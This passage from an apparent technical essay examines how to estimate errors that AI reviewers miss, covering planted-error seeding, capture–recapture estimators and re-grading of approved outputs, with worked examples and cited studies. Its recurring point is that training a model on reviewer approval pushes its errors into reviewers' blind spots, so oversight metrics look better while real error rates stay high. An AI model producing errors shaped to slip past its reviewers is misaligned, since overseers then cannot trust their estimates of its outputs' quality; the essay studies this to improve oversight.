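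The average also combines very different catch rates for different types of error. Under the ordinary prompt, Pixtral-Large caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, while Qwen caught at most 28%. Pixtral-Large caught 20% to 36% of the numbers that contradicted a table, and Qwen caught 1% to 3%. Whether or not they could see the figures, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a sentence saying that accuracy falls with depth in a paper whose tables show it rising.

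Reversed trends were therefore undetectable to this pair of reviewers under that prompt, although a person with the table open would see them quickly. The seeding formula can't estimate how many such errors remain. The reviewers catch no seeded errors and no natural ones, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The review provides no information about reversed trends, and only someone who counts each type of error separately would notice this.

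Stronger reviewers catch far more errors, but still unevenly. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were of four types and three levels of severity. Each copy of a paper contained at most four planted errors, to keep them sparse. Twelve review systems read the copies, and a panel of three models from different developers judged which planted errors each review had found. A person checked those judgements for only one paper. The table gives recall for three of the systems. Skepthical, the team's own system, combines several models with tools that run calculations and fetch the cited papers.

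| Reviewer | Field | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | Astrophysics | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | Machine learning | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 81% |
| Skepthical | Astrophysics | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| Skepthical | Machine learning | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | Astrophysics | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% |

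Suppose GPT-5.5 found ten real citation errors in a set of astrophysics papers. Its overall recall of 61% would imply a total of about 16 citation errors, but its recall on citation errors alone would imply about 55. Zubeldia and colleagues caution that the types of error they planted may not match those that occur naturally. The table shows why this matters, since the overall recall is an average over the mix of types they chose.

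A smaller test in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows that recall also depends on the error rate a reviewer is told to expect. A single AI reviewer checked briefs of nine financial figures against company filings. It could look up any number of the figures, and the prompt set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error. When the prompt gave the true error rate, three in four reviews checked nothing at a rate of 2%, and every review checked every figure at rates of 10% and above. In another comparison, the true rate was 30%. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when the prompt gave the rate as 3%, and in none when it gave the true rate.

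Planted errors raise the error rate, and a reviewer who knows that a batch is full of them may check it more thoroughly than ordinary work. Measured recall is then too high and the estimate of undetected errors too low. Training on approval makes this worse because natural errors become rarer, so the same number of planted errors stands out more. Lijo tested one model that was following the costs in its prompt, and doesn't claim that people behave the same way. Lijo also planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the model that wrote the briefs made no errors in 140 of them. The reviewer caught 89% of the planted figures copied from the wrong company, which left a visible duplicate in the brief, and 44% to 67% of each other kind of planted error.

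### Are small planted faults good stand-ins for real ones?

Software testers have an answer to the objection that planted errors look nothing like real ones. In mutation analysis, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. Tests kill a mutant if they detect the change; otherwise it survives. The tool applies its changes throughout the program, so the choice of errors doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a typical bug. Gopinath, Görz and Groce (2022), in *Mutation Analysis*, defend the method with two hypotheses. The first is that a faulty program is usually only a few small edits away from a correct one. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests able to detect simple faults will very probably detect complex ones too. They cite work estimating that such tests detect more than 99% of complex faults.

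Gopinath and colleagues conclude from this that the number of surviving mutants ranks programs by the defects they still contain after testing. Suppose a program contains a fault so small that one of the changes undoes it, which makes one of the mutants the correct program. To kill that mutant, a tester would have to write a test that the faulty program passes and the correct one fails. In doing so, the tester would notice that the expected result is wrong and fix the fault instead. If the fault remains, the mutant has therefore survived. For larger faults, the argument relies on coupling. They claim only a ranking, not that the number of surviving mutants equals the number of defects.

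This argument relies on two assumptions that training a model against its reviewer undermines. The first is that faults are slips a developer makes in turning an idea into code, which have no particular tendency to escape the tests. After training on approval, however, the errors that remain are the ones that got past the reviewer, whatever they look like. The second is that the tester recognises a wrong result on seeing it, which nobody does with an undetectable error.

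The worked example shows how ranking reviewers by their seed scores can fail. Suppose a second reviewer catches 60% of every kind of error, including those the first can't see. The first reviewer scores 76.7% on the seeds and the second scores 60%. This ranking is correct before training, when the first would leave 62 errors among the approved outputs and the second would leave 80. After training with substitution against the first reviewer, the seeds and scores are the same but the ranking is wrong, because the first now leaves 64 errors and the second leaves 36.

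Gopinath and colleagues describe a similar selection effect in collections of real bugs. Developers routinely run a tool called AFL, which feeds programs large numbers of generated inputs, and fix whatever it finds before release. The collections therefore contain few bugs that AFL finds easily, so tests built on them undervalue AFL. Mutants, which are programs with deliberately planted errors, avoid this bias because they don't come from past bugs, but for the same reason they can't show which errors a selection process has left behind. They are still useful for comparing reviewers on outputs from a model that hasn't been trained against any of those reviewers.

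### When the estimate comes out too high

Seeding overestimates the number of errors when the seeds are harder to catch than the natural errors, because measured recall is then too low. In the worked example, planting only hard errors would give a measured recall of 50% and a pre-training estimate of 138 / 0.5 = 276, well above the real 200. In that example, the estimate exceeds the real total whenever less than about 47% of the seeds are easy.

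| Per 1,000 outputs | Caught by the reviewer | Estimate, two easy seeds to one hard | Estimate, hard seeds only | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 138 | 180 | 276 | 200 |
| After filtering | 25.8 | 34 | 52 | 62 |
| After substitution | 25.8 | 34 | 52 | 90 |

Training removes this margin. After either kind of training, even the hardest seeds produce an estimate below the real number, because the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching each of those seeds but catches only 42% or 29% of the real errors. Planting difficult seeds is a sensible precaution when the model hasn't been trained on the reviewers' verdicts. When it has, difficult seeds raise the estimate, but it is still a lower bound.

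Two other mistakes push the estimate up. The first is counting a seed as a missed error when it isn't an error. Gopinath and colleagues report that between 10% and 40% of mutants may behave exactly like the original program, and counting those as missed makes recall look lower than it is. The second is counting false flags as natural errors found. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave their reviewers clean copies of the papers, the panel judged 30% of the mathematical objections false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, pooling the systems built on leading models. An estimator who accepted every such objection would count up to three times as many errors as the reviewers had really found. An estimate inflated in either way shouldn't count as a lower bound, even if it happens to look cautious.

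### Choices that improve the estimate

Measuring recall separately for each type of error, as Lloyd and colleagues suggested, keeps the estimate from depending on the mix of seeds. After training in the worked example, the reviewer catches 10.8 easy errors and 15 hard ones. Dividing by recalls of 0.9 and 0.5 gives 12 and 30, or 42 altogether, compared with 34 from the pooled recall. This method doesn't require guessing the new ratio of easy to hard errors, but someone has to sort the natural errors by type, and each type needs enough seeds for a stable recall figure. Types with a measured recall of zero belong in the report too, without an estimated count.

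Seeds should also resemble errors that reviewers are known to have missed. User complaints and later corrections to approved work are good sources. For example, a fix that a maintainer made a week after accepting a change shows what the review missed. Seeds based on these errors are likely to be harder to catch than invented ones, but they still represent only the missed errors that somebody eventually noticed. Gopinath and colleagues describe the same bias in collections of old bugs.

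The seeds need replacing after each round of training, because old seeds reflect the errors of an earlier model and reviewers may remember them. Seeds also have to stay out of the training data. If the developer trains on rejected seeds along with the other rejected outputs, the model learns to avoid those errors, and recall on the same types then measures how well reviewers catch errors the model no longer makes. McAleese and colleagues suggest, as future work, training a model to insert the errors so that they look more like the model's own.

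On tasks with known answers, the model's own wrong outputs make better seeds. The known answers identify these errors, and reviewers see them mixed in with the other outputs. In the worked example after substitution, the reviewer would catch 28.7% of such seeds, and 25.8 / 0.287 gives the correct total of 90. This works because the seeds include errors that nobody would have thought to write. The estimate then depends on the assumption that the model goes wrong in the same ways on tasks without known answers, which are usually the tasks where the estimate is needed.

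For those tasks, a person or a model has to invent the seeds, and can only invent kinds of errors they already know. Seed writers usually come from the same team as the reviewers and share their training, tools and habits, so they will probably fail to plant the errors that the reviewers fail to look for. Reviewers could catch every seed and still miss any number of errors of a kind nobody has thought of.

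## Using the overlap between reviewers to estimate what all of them missed

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how many errors they all missed. It needs no planted errors, which test reviewers only on mistakes that somebody thought of.

### The two-reviewer formula

Suppose reviewer A finds n1 errors, reviewer B finds n2, and m errors appear on both lists. B has then found m of A's n1 errors. If B is as likely to find an error that A missed as one that A found, B must have found the same share of all N errors:

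n2 / N = m / n1, so N = n1 × n2 / m

Biologists call this the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. Das, Kennedy and Jewell (2021), in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*, credit the two-list version to Petersen, who estimated the abundance of plaice in 1896, and mention that Laplace had estimated the population of France by capture–recapture in 1802. Subtracting the errors that at least one reviewer found leaves the number that both missed:

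errors both missed = errors only A found × errors only B found / errors both found

The seeding formula is the same equation with the list of planted errors in place of A's findings. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports that Basin replaced Mills's planted faults with a second tester in 1973.

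The estimate is right on average only under certain conditions:

- The reviewers work independently, so A's catching an error has no effect on B's chance of catching it. Reviewers who confer agree too often, which raises m and lowers the estimate.
- All errors are equally easy for a given reviewer to find. The reviewers themselves may differ in skill.
- The analyst matches findings correctly. Briand and colleagues had two people merge the inspectors' lists, because one defect could show up in several places and each inspector might describe it differently. A missed match lowers m and raises the estimate. Matching is automatic when reviewers approve or reject whole outputs, as in the worked example.
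- Both reviewers read the same version. If somebody corrects the outputs after A's review, B can't find what A found.

In the worked example, whose figures are invented expected counts, each reviewer finds 138 errors before training. They have 112.2 of these in common, 120 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 97.2 easy errors and 60 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15 hard ones. The estimate is therefore 138 × 138 / 112.2 = 169.7 errors in total. Together the reviewers find 163.8, so the estimated number missed by both is 5.9. The real number is 36.2, which includes 1.2 easy errors, 15 hard ones and the 20 undetectable ones.

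The table adds the two kinds of training. An output counts as approved if neither reviewer flags it.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Before training | After filtering | After substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by each reviewer | 138 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Found by both | 112.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Estimated errors in all | 169.7 | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| Real errors in all | 200 | 62 | 90 |
| Estimated errors both missed | 5.9 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
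| Real errors both missed | 36.2 | 27.6 | 55.6 |
| Estimated residual error rate | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Real residual error rate | 4.3% | 2.9% | 5.8% |

After substitution, the estimate of missed errors falls by more than a quarter, while the real number rises by more than half. With a single reviewer, the same training lowered the residual error rate slightly, from 7.2% to 6.6%. With two, it raises the rate because the second reviewer, B, now catches far fewer of the errors that A lets through. B caught 25.8 of 62 before training and catches 8.6 of 64.2 afterwards.

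The makeup of the shortfall changes too. Before training, the estimate is 30.3 errors too low, 20 because some errors are undetectable and 10.3 because the others are not equally easy to find. After substitution, it is 51.3 too low, and undetectable errors account for 48. Statisticians have good methods for correcting for unequal difficulty, but after training on approval, unequal difficulty accounts for only 3.3 of the missing errors.

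### Unequal difficulty and Chao's lower bound

Some errors are easy for most reviewers and others are hard for most. Such reviewers agree more often than chance would make them agree, because their lists both fill up with the easy errors. If each error has its own detection probability for A and for B, and the reviewers otherwise work independently, the formula gives in expectation

estimate = N / (1 + covariance of the two probabilities / (A's recall × B's recall))

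The covariance measures whether errors that are easy for A to find also tend to be easy for B. In the example, A and B have the same probability of finding each error, so the covariance is the variance of p, 0.085, and the estimate is 200 / (1 + 0.085 / 0.476) = 169.7. A variance can't be negative, so two reviewers with the same probabilities will on average produce an estimate that is too low or, at best, exact.

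An estimator that Chao published in 1987 treats the result openly as a lower bound. It needs only two counts, the number of errors that exactly one reviewer found (f1) and the number that exactly two found (f2). With k reviewers:

errors all missed ≥ (k − 1)/k × f1² / (2 × f2)

The inequality follows from comparing three expected counts. For an error with detection probability p, let r be the odds of catching it, p / (1 − p), and let w be the chance that all k reviewers miss it, (1 − p)^k. The expected number of errors that all reviewers miss is the sum of w over all errors. The expected f1 is k times the sum of w × r, and the expected f2 is k(k − 1)/2 times the sum of w × r². With w as weights, the average of r² is at least the square of the average of r, however much the errors differ in difficulty. Rearranging gives the formula. The two sides are equal when every error is equally easy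 to find. An undetectable error has r = 0, so it adds one to the number of missed errors and nothing to f1 or f2, which leaves the bound valid but one error further below the true count.

For two reviewers who find equally many errors, Chao's bound equals the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. Its advantage appears with more reviewers. Before training, the estimated total rises from 169.7 with two reviewers to 176.7 with three and 179.4 with four, and it would settle at 180. After substitution there are 90 errors, but the estimates are 38.7, 41.4 and 41.9, and they would settle at 42. In this example, a steady estimate means only that the team has nearly finished counting the errors its reviewers could catch, but a team that adds reviewers until the estimate stops moving might well conclude that little remains to be found.

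### Why no analysis of the records can count undetectable errors

One might hope that a cleverer estimator would get from 180 to 200. It can't, and the proof is short.

Each output's record has one digit per reviewer, 1 if the reviewer flagged it and 0 if not. With two reviewers, the possible records are 11, 10, 01 and 00. A correct output always gets 00, because the reviewers in the example raise no false alarms. An undetectable error also always gets 00. Replacing a correct output with an undetectable error therefore changes neither that output's record nor the probabilities of the other outputs' records. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 180 detectable errors, the distribution of review records is the same whether 0, 20, 48 or all 820 of the remaining outputs are undetectably wrong.

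An estimate is calculated from the reviewers' records, so if the records have the same distribution however many undetectable errors there are, the estimate does too. If there are 180 detectable errors, a method that gives 200 on average when there are also 20 undetectable ones will still give 200 on average when there are none or 300, although the true totals are then 180 and 480. The method can be right in only one of these cases, and the records don't show which one holds.

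Confidence intervals have the same problem. For an interval to contain the true total 95% of the time, however many undetectable errors there are, it has to reach 1,000 in at least 95% of batches, which means allowing that every output might be wrong. Bayesian analysis, which updates prior beliefs on the data, doesn't help either. Every number of undetectable errors makes the records equally probable, so reading the records doesn't change an analyst's beliefs about that number unless the analyst already believed that undetectable errors tend to occur alongside, say, hard ones. Any change then depends on that prior belief.

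The argument holds for any number of reviewers, whether or not they work independently and however skilled they are. It applies to a hundred reviewers who all have zero chance of catching the error. Das and colleagues make the general point that, without further assumptions, records of the items on at least one list are completely uninformative about the share of items on none.

### Errors that are merely very hard to catch

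The total number of errors can be impossible to identify even if every error has some chance of being found. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, shows that the problem arises not only when some detection probabilities are zero but also when all of them lie above some positive minimum. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, had shown that different reasonable assumptions about how detection probabilities vary can predict almost identical records from populations of very different sizes, and that even very large samples won't tell them apart. Huggins (2001), in *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, had already concluded that the total is not identified unless the analyst imposes conditions.

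*On the Identifiability of Latent Class Models for Multiple-Systems Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, 2020) gives a pair of populations that shows how this happens. Translated to review, each population has two kinds of error and two equally skilled reviewers.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Harder kind | 50% of errors, 24.75% chance each | 85.7% of errors, 49.5% chance each |
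| Easier kind | 50% of errors, 74.25% chance each | 14.3% of errors, 99% chance each |
| Found by both, as a share of errors found | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Found by A only, and by B only | 27.6% each | 27.6% each |
| Missed by both, as a share of all errors | 31.6% | 21.9% |

Suppose the reviewers find 1,000 errors between them, with the same overlap in both populations. They have missed 463 errors in the first population and 280 in the second. The Lincoln–Petersen formula gives an estimate of 170 missed errors for both, the number that fits that overlap if all errors are equally easy to find.

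The worked example behaves the same way when the undetectable errors become barely detectable. If each reviewer has a 1% chance of catching each of the 48 such errors that exist after substitution, the estimated total rises from 38.7 to 40.1, while the true total is still 90. The proof, which covers probabilities of exactly zero, therefore also describes the 1% case quite well.

Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied to Link that the total is identified within the families of distributions that analysts commonly use. That is correct, but an analyst has to pick the family, and the records may fit another family equally well. Even within a chosen family, identification can require many reviewers. Aleshin-Guendel shows that if errors fall into a known number of kinds, with a separate detection probability for each kind and reviewer, the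 total is identified only when there are at least twice as many reviewers as kinds. A program for such models allows five kinds by default, which would need ten lists (the equivalent of reviewers), and researchers have used such models to estimate killings and disappearances from fewer than ten. A study estimating the numbers of sex workers and of people who inject drugs in Uganda allowed ten kinds with only three lists.

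Another reply comes from Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), who show in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* that a fuller likelihood, which also uses the total number of individuals found, produces an estimate of the undetected share that settles on a definite value. That value is the sharpest lower bound the data can support. This is useful for estimating errors, as long as nobody reads the figure as the total.

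### Estimating only the errors that reviewers could have found

*Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) estimates the size of the observable population instead of the whole population. The observable population includes only individuals whose chance of appearing on at least one list exceeds a chosen threshold. In the worked example with two reviewers, the chance that at least one of them finds an error is 99% for an easy error and 75% for a hard one. Any threshold below 75% therefore gives an observable population of 180 before training and 42 afterwards.

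Their reason for giving up on the rest is clearest in the case where the analyst knows the detection probability of every error found. An error that had a one-in-two chance of being found stands for two errors, itself and one that the reviewers missed. An error that had a one-in-a-hundred chance stands for a hundred, so finding it raises the estimate by a hundred. Johndrow and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of such an estimate is N times the average of 1/p − 1, where p is now the chance of being found at all. This average is infinite for some ordinary mixtures of errors, including one in which every p between 0 and 1 is equally common.

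With a threshold a, the mean squared error is at most the size of the observable population times 1/a − 1. For 180 observable errors and a threshold of 10%, the estimate is typically off by at most about 40 errors. Lowering the threshold to 1% includes more of the hard errors, but the estimate can then typically be off by as much as 133. In practice the analyst has to estimate the probabilities with a model, so real estimates do worse. Even so, an estimate of the observable part is often closer to the full total than a direct estimate of that total, because it varies less.

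This approach labels the number accurately for a review process, but it doesn't show whether training has made the outputs safer to use. In the example, the observable population falls by 77% after substitution, while the number of errors that get past both reviewers rises from 36.2 to 55.6, because training has moved errors from above the threshold to below it.

In newer estimators, the same limit appears as an assumption called positivity. The estimator by Das and colleagues lets detection probabilities vary with recorded features, such as the type or length of an output. It assumes that the two reviewers are independent among outputs with the same features, and that outputs with any combination of features have some chance of appearing on both lists, which is the positivity assumption. An analyst can check positivity for the combinations that appear in the records, but a type of error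 that no reviewer ever flags never enters the data, so the check passes and the estimate leaves that type out.

Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, weaken the first requirement. With more than two lists, two of them need to be independent only among individuals that all the other lists missed. This assumption is still untestable, because it concerns the individuals we have least information about, and the method has its own positivity condition. Their paper adds a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the estimate for assumed departures from independence. You, van der Laan and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs*, compared several identifying assumptions and found that the choice changes the estimate dramatically. They advise using only an assumption that the design of the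 study guarantees. A team can guarantee that its reviewers don't talk to one another, but not that they have no blind spots in common, and AI reviewers often share them.

### The record in software inspection

Software engineers have tested the method more thoroughly than anyone else who looks for errors in written work. In an inspection, several people read a design or a program and list its defects. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's first use in inspections to 1992, by Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs. Their inspectors searched a design separately before they met. Nobody knew the true number of defects, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. Briand and colleagues report that the inspectors thought they did.

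Agreement of this kind is weak evidence, because the people who judged the estimate had themselves missed the defects. It still has some value, as Briand and colleagues cite a later study in which inspectors' guesses of how much they had found had a median error of zero. But a guess can only be scored against defects that somebody eventually knew about.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects each, running 1,000 inspections per scenario. In one group of scenarios, each inspector had a 72% chance of catching an easy defect and an 8% chance of catching a hard one, so no defect was undetectable. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate was typically 3% too low when all the defects were easy, 30% too low when a third were hard, and 57% too low when two thirds were hard.

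Briand and colleagues used real inspections in which professionals at a NASA centre had read eight requirements documents. Each document contained 15 to 29 known defects and had six to eight inspectors. The researchers formed every possible team of two or more from these inspectors and compared each team's estimate with the known number of defects. The table shows the median errors of the three estimators whose results varied least.

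| Estimator | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes equal defects and equal inspectors | −36% | −28% |
| Assumes equal defects, allows unequal inspectors (Lincoln–Petersen when there are two) | −45% | −34% |
| Jackknife: allows unequal defects, assumes equal inspectors | −52% | −28% |

Estimators based on Chao's work had median errors closer to zero but sometimes overshot badly, and the largest estimate from a team of three was fifteen times the real number. Briand and colleagues considered a typical error above 20% too large to be useful, and concluded that the method needs at least four inspectors. With four or more, they recommend the jackknife. For k reviewers, its simplest form is the number of errors found plus (k − 1)/k times the number that only one reviewer found. Many teams have fewer than four inspectors, and El-Emam and Laitenberger argue that two is a sensible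 number for code, citing an experiment in which four found hardly more than two.

In the worked example with four reviewers, the jackknife estimate is 187.8 errors when the model has not been trained on the reviewers' verdicts, close to the real total of 200. After substitution, the estimate is 45.8, while the real total is 90.

The true shortfalls at NASA may also be larger than those Briand and colleagues measured. In half of the documents, the known defects were those found in later stages of development, so the total they compared the estimates with leaves out any defect that was never found.

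They also tried scaling up each estimate by the typical shortfall seen on other documents. This failed for teams of two and three. Estimates that had been far too low stayed too low, and those that had been nearly right became too high. The correction also increased the variance of the jackknife estimates for two inspectors by a factor of 3.7. Training would make such a correction even less reliable. In the example, the right correction factor for two reviewers rises from 1.18 before training to 2.33 after substitution, so a team still multiplying by 1.18 would report 45.6 errors.

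Other experiments point mostly the same way. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that inspections don't fully satisfy the method's assumptions and that it therefore underestimates the remaining faults. They tried grouping faults by how many inspectors had found them and estimating each group separately. As Briand and colleagues describe it, the readers were looking for language errors in a text. Splitting the errors into those found by more and by less than 40% of the inspectors still gave an underestimate, though a smaller one, while separating out the errors that only one person had found gave an overestimate. In a 1998 experiment on C programs by two of the same researchers, however, the standard estimator was too high throughout, which they attributed to the inspectors having found nearly all the defects.

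Ahrefors and colleagues reviewed the first ten years of this work. Most of the studies evaluated estimators, and most of those recommended the jackknife. The field lacked experience of using the method on real projects.

El-Emam and Laitenberger point out that an estimate that is too low can still lead to the right decision. Suppose a company repeats any inspection that finds less than 57% of the defects, which was the average in the studies they reviewed. An inspection that finds 20 of 30 defects correctly passes, even if the method puts the total at 24. The error changes the decision only if it moves the estimated share of defects found across the 57% limit. Before training, the two reviewers in the worked example find 82% of all errors and the method estimates 97%, so the batch passes either way. After substitution, they find 38% and the method estimates 89%, so the rule accepts a batch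 that it should send back.

### Reviewers who look for different things

The formula can also overestimate the total. Das and colleagues describe two regions with equal populations. One list includes 90% of the people in the first region and 10% of those in the second, and the other list does the reverse. Each list covers half of the population, but somebody on the second list has only an 18% chance of being on the first.

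The same thing happens when reviewers specialise. Suppose a batch has 100 coding errors and 100 citation errors. Reviewer A catches 90 of the coding errors and 10 of the citation errors, and B does the opposite. Each finds 100 errors and they have 18 in common, so the formula gives 100 × 100 / 18 = 556 errors. The batch has only 200, and the reviewers missed 18 of them. The covariance is negative here because errors that are easy for one reviewer are hard for the other. If the batch also contained undetectable errors, 556 would be a lower bound only if there were at least 356 of them, and no one can tell from the records whether there are.

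Reviewers often specialise by design. Briand and colleagues mention perspective-based reading, in which each inspector looks for particular types of defect, and giving each AI reviewer its own checklist does much the same. This is a good way to find more errors, but it breaks the assumption behind the estimate. Correcting for dependence between reviewers is possible in principle. Chun (2006), in *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model*, uses the correlations among inspectors and reports better results than methods that assume independence. However, errors that are on nobody's checklist can't contribute to those correlations, so the correction doesn't account for them.

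The simpler remedy is to apply the formula to each type of error separately. A finds 90 coding errors, B finds 10 and they share 9, which gives 90 × 10 / 9 = 100, and the same calculation works for the citation errors. Within one type, errors that are easy for one reviewer are more likely to be easy for the other too, so the estimate is again biased downward. Estimates for separate types also use smaller counts, so they vary more, and a type with no shared findings has no estimate.

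False alarms also inflate the estimated total, because reviewers rarely raise the same one. If each reviewer in the worked example also rejected 20 correct outputs before training, with none in common, the estimate would be 158 × 158 / 112.2 = 222 instead of 169.7. With 10 false alarms each it would be 195, which is close to the true total only by accident. As with seeding, somebody has to check the flagged outputs before the estimate is calculated.

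An estimate from overlapping findings is therefore a lower bound if errors that are easy for one reviewer are on the whole no harder than average for the others, if the analyst has removed false alarms and matched the findings correctly, and if both reviewers read the same version. Even then, it is a lower bound only on average. After substitution the two reviewers share about 17 findings out of 26 each, and if chance reduced the overlap to 12, the estimate would rise from 39 to 56. A larger overlap than expected would lower it. Because of this chance variation, a team that reviews several batches should add up the counts before applying the formula.

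## Grading approved outputs a second time

Capture–recapture needs two people to read the same outputs. Re-grading takes less work, because the second person reads only a sample of what the first one approved. Any error that the second person misses is also missing from the estimate.

### The procedure

1. List every approved output, including any that an automatic filter let through unread.
2. Draw a random sample from the list.
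3. Mix in some outputs that the first reviewer rejected, remove all verdicts and comments, and shuffle.
4. Have somebody other than the first reviewer grade every output in the mixture.
5. Where the second grader reports an error in an approved output, settle the disagreement with evidence, such as a failing test or the source that the output misreports.
6. Divide the confirmed errors among the approved outputs by the number of approved outputs in the sample.

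Lawyers have worked out this procedure in detail. Each side in a US lawsuit must hand over the documents that bear on the case, so reviewers sort large collections into relevant and irrelevant piles. A relevant document in the irrelevant pile corresponds to an error among approved outputs. In an antitrust case about peanut farming, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia issued a *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) that required each party to draw 300 documents from its relevant pile and up to 2,500 from the other. An expert on the case then labeled the merged sample without knowing which pile each document came from. Multiplying the share of relevant documents in the sample from the irrelevant pile by the size of that pile gave the estimated number missed. If too many important documents remained, the party had to continue its review and repeat the test. The parties also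 had to consider how new and important the missed documents were, because the number missed doesn't depend on how serious each miss is.

### Why the sample must be random and the grader blind

The calculation applies the sample's error rate to the whole pile, which works only if every approved output had the same chance of being in the sample. Picking the most doubtful outputs catches more errors. When Gulati and Wunder could send only 5% of answers for review, a classifier using the model's internal activations caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the model's own confidence score did. But the error rate among doubtful outputs is a poor estimate of the rate among the rest.

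Sampling the doubtful outputs separately from the rest lets a grader concentrate on likely errors and still estimate the overall error rate. Suppose the grader checks the 100 most doubtful of 862 approved outputs and finds 12 errors, then checks a random 100 of the other 762 and finds 2. The estimate is 12 + 2 × 7.62, or about 27 errors, which is 3.2% of the approved outputs. Extrapolating from the doubtful outputs alone would have given 12%. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, recommend a similar design for legal review, with separate estimates of what keyword searches, software and human reviewers each wrongly excluded.

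Graders can also bias a random sample by skipping outputs that are hard to judge. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues were allowed to decline tasks but declined only 4%, mostly because the tasks were broken or not in English.

Blinding matters because a grader who knows an output was approved has reason to expect no error. Lijo's AI reviewer let more wrong figures through when its prompt made errors sound rare, and telling a grader that an output was already approved suggests much the same thing. Hiding the verdict is not enough if the sample contains only approved outputs, since the grader may know or guess that. In legal work, *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, warns that sampling only the discarded documents can make a review look more complete than it was. It recommends also sampling the documents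 coded as relevant.

People also tend to rate their own work generously, so the first reviewer shouldn't do the second grading. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did.

Even file names can reveal the answer. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) used a language model to judge whether AI reviewers' claims about code were true, and tested it on a mix of true claims and deliberately falsified ones. In the first version of the test, the two kinds had different identifiers and alternated in order, so the model could have scored perfectly from those cues alone. Kwon replaced that test with one that had neutral identifiers and a shuffled order.

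### A second grader of the same strength

The figures in the worked example are invented expected counts. Before training, the approved outputs still contain 12 easy errors, 30 hard ones and 20 undetectable ones. A second grader with the same abilities as the first reviewer finds 10.8 of the easy errors, 15 of the hard ones and none of the undetectable ones. The table assumes that this grader checks every approved output and raises no false alarms.

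| Per 1,000 outputs | Before training | After filtering | After substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the first reviewer | 862 | 974.2 | 974.2 |
| Errors among them | 62 | 36.2 | 64.2 |
| Errors the second grader finds | 25.8 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Second grader's recall on these errors | 42% | 24% | 13% |
| Residual error rate from re-grading | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| True residual error rate | 7.2% | 3.7% | 6.6% |

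With substitution, the measured rate falls by 71% and the true rate by 8%. A team that re-graded approved outputs from both versions of the model would report a large improvement in the work that reaches users, even though there was almost none.

The reason is that, without false alarms,

rate from re-grading = residual error rate × second grader's recall on the approved errors

The recall in this formula is lower than the 69% the same grader would achieve on unreviewed outputs, because the first reviewer has already removed most of the easy errors. Training then lowers this recall to 13%. More graders of the same kind would help a little. With an unlimited number, the estimate would rise from 3.0% to 4.9% before training, and from 0.9% to 1.7% after substitution.

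The rejected outputs in the mixture allow a partial correction because they show what share of known errors the second grader catches. Before training, the grader catches 112.2 of the 138 outputs that the first reviewer rejected, or 81%. Dividing the measured 3.0% by 0.81 gives 3.7%. After substitution, the same correction turns 0.9% into 1.3%. This is equivalent to the two-reviewer capture–recapture formula and has the same weakness, which is that the errors the first reviewer caught are easier to detect than the ones that got through.

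### Answers rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues had the CriticGPT model critique a large set of ChatGPT answers from real training data, most of them not about code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When a critique claimed a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first had rated flawless.

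The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that the true rate of bad answers was 24% or that unaided people found a quarter of them. The 6% is a share of all answers rated flawless, as in ordinary re-grading. The 24% is a share of only those in which the critic claimed a problem, and McAleese and colleagues don't report how many there were. If the critic claimed a problem in a tenth of the answers rated flawless, the confirmed problems come to 2.4% of all such answers. If it did so in a quarter, they come to 6%, the same as unaided people found, and if it did so in three quarters, they come to 18%.

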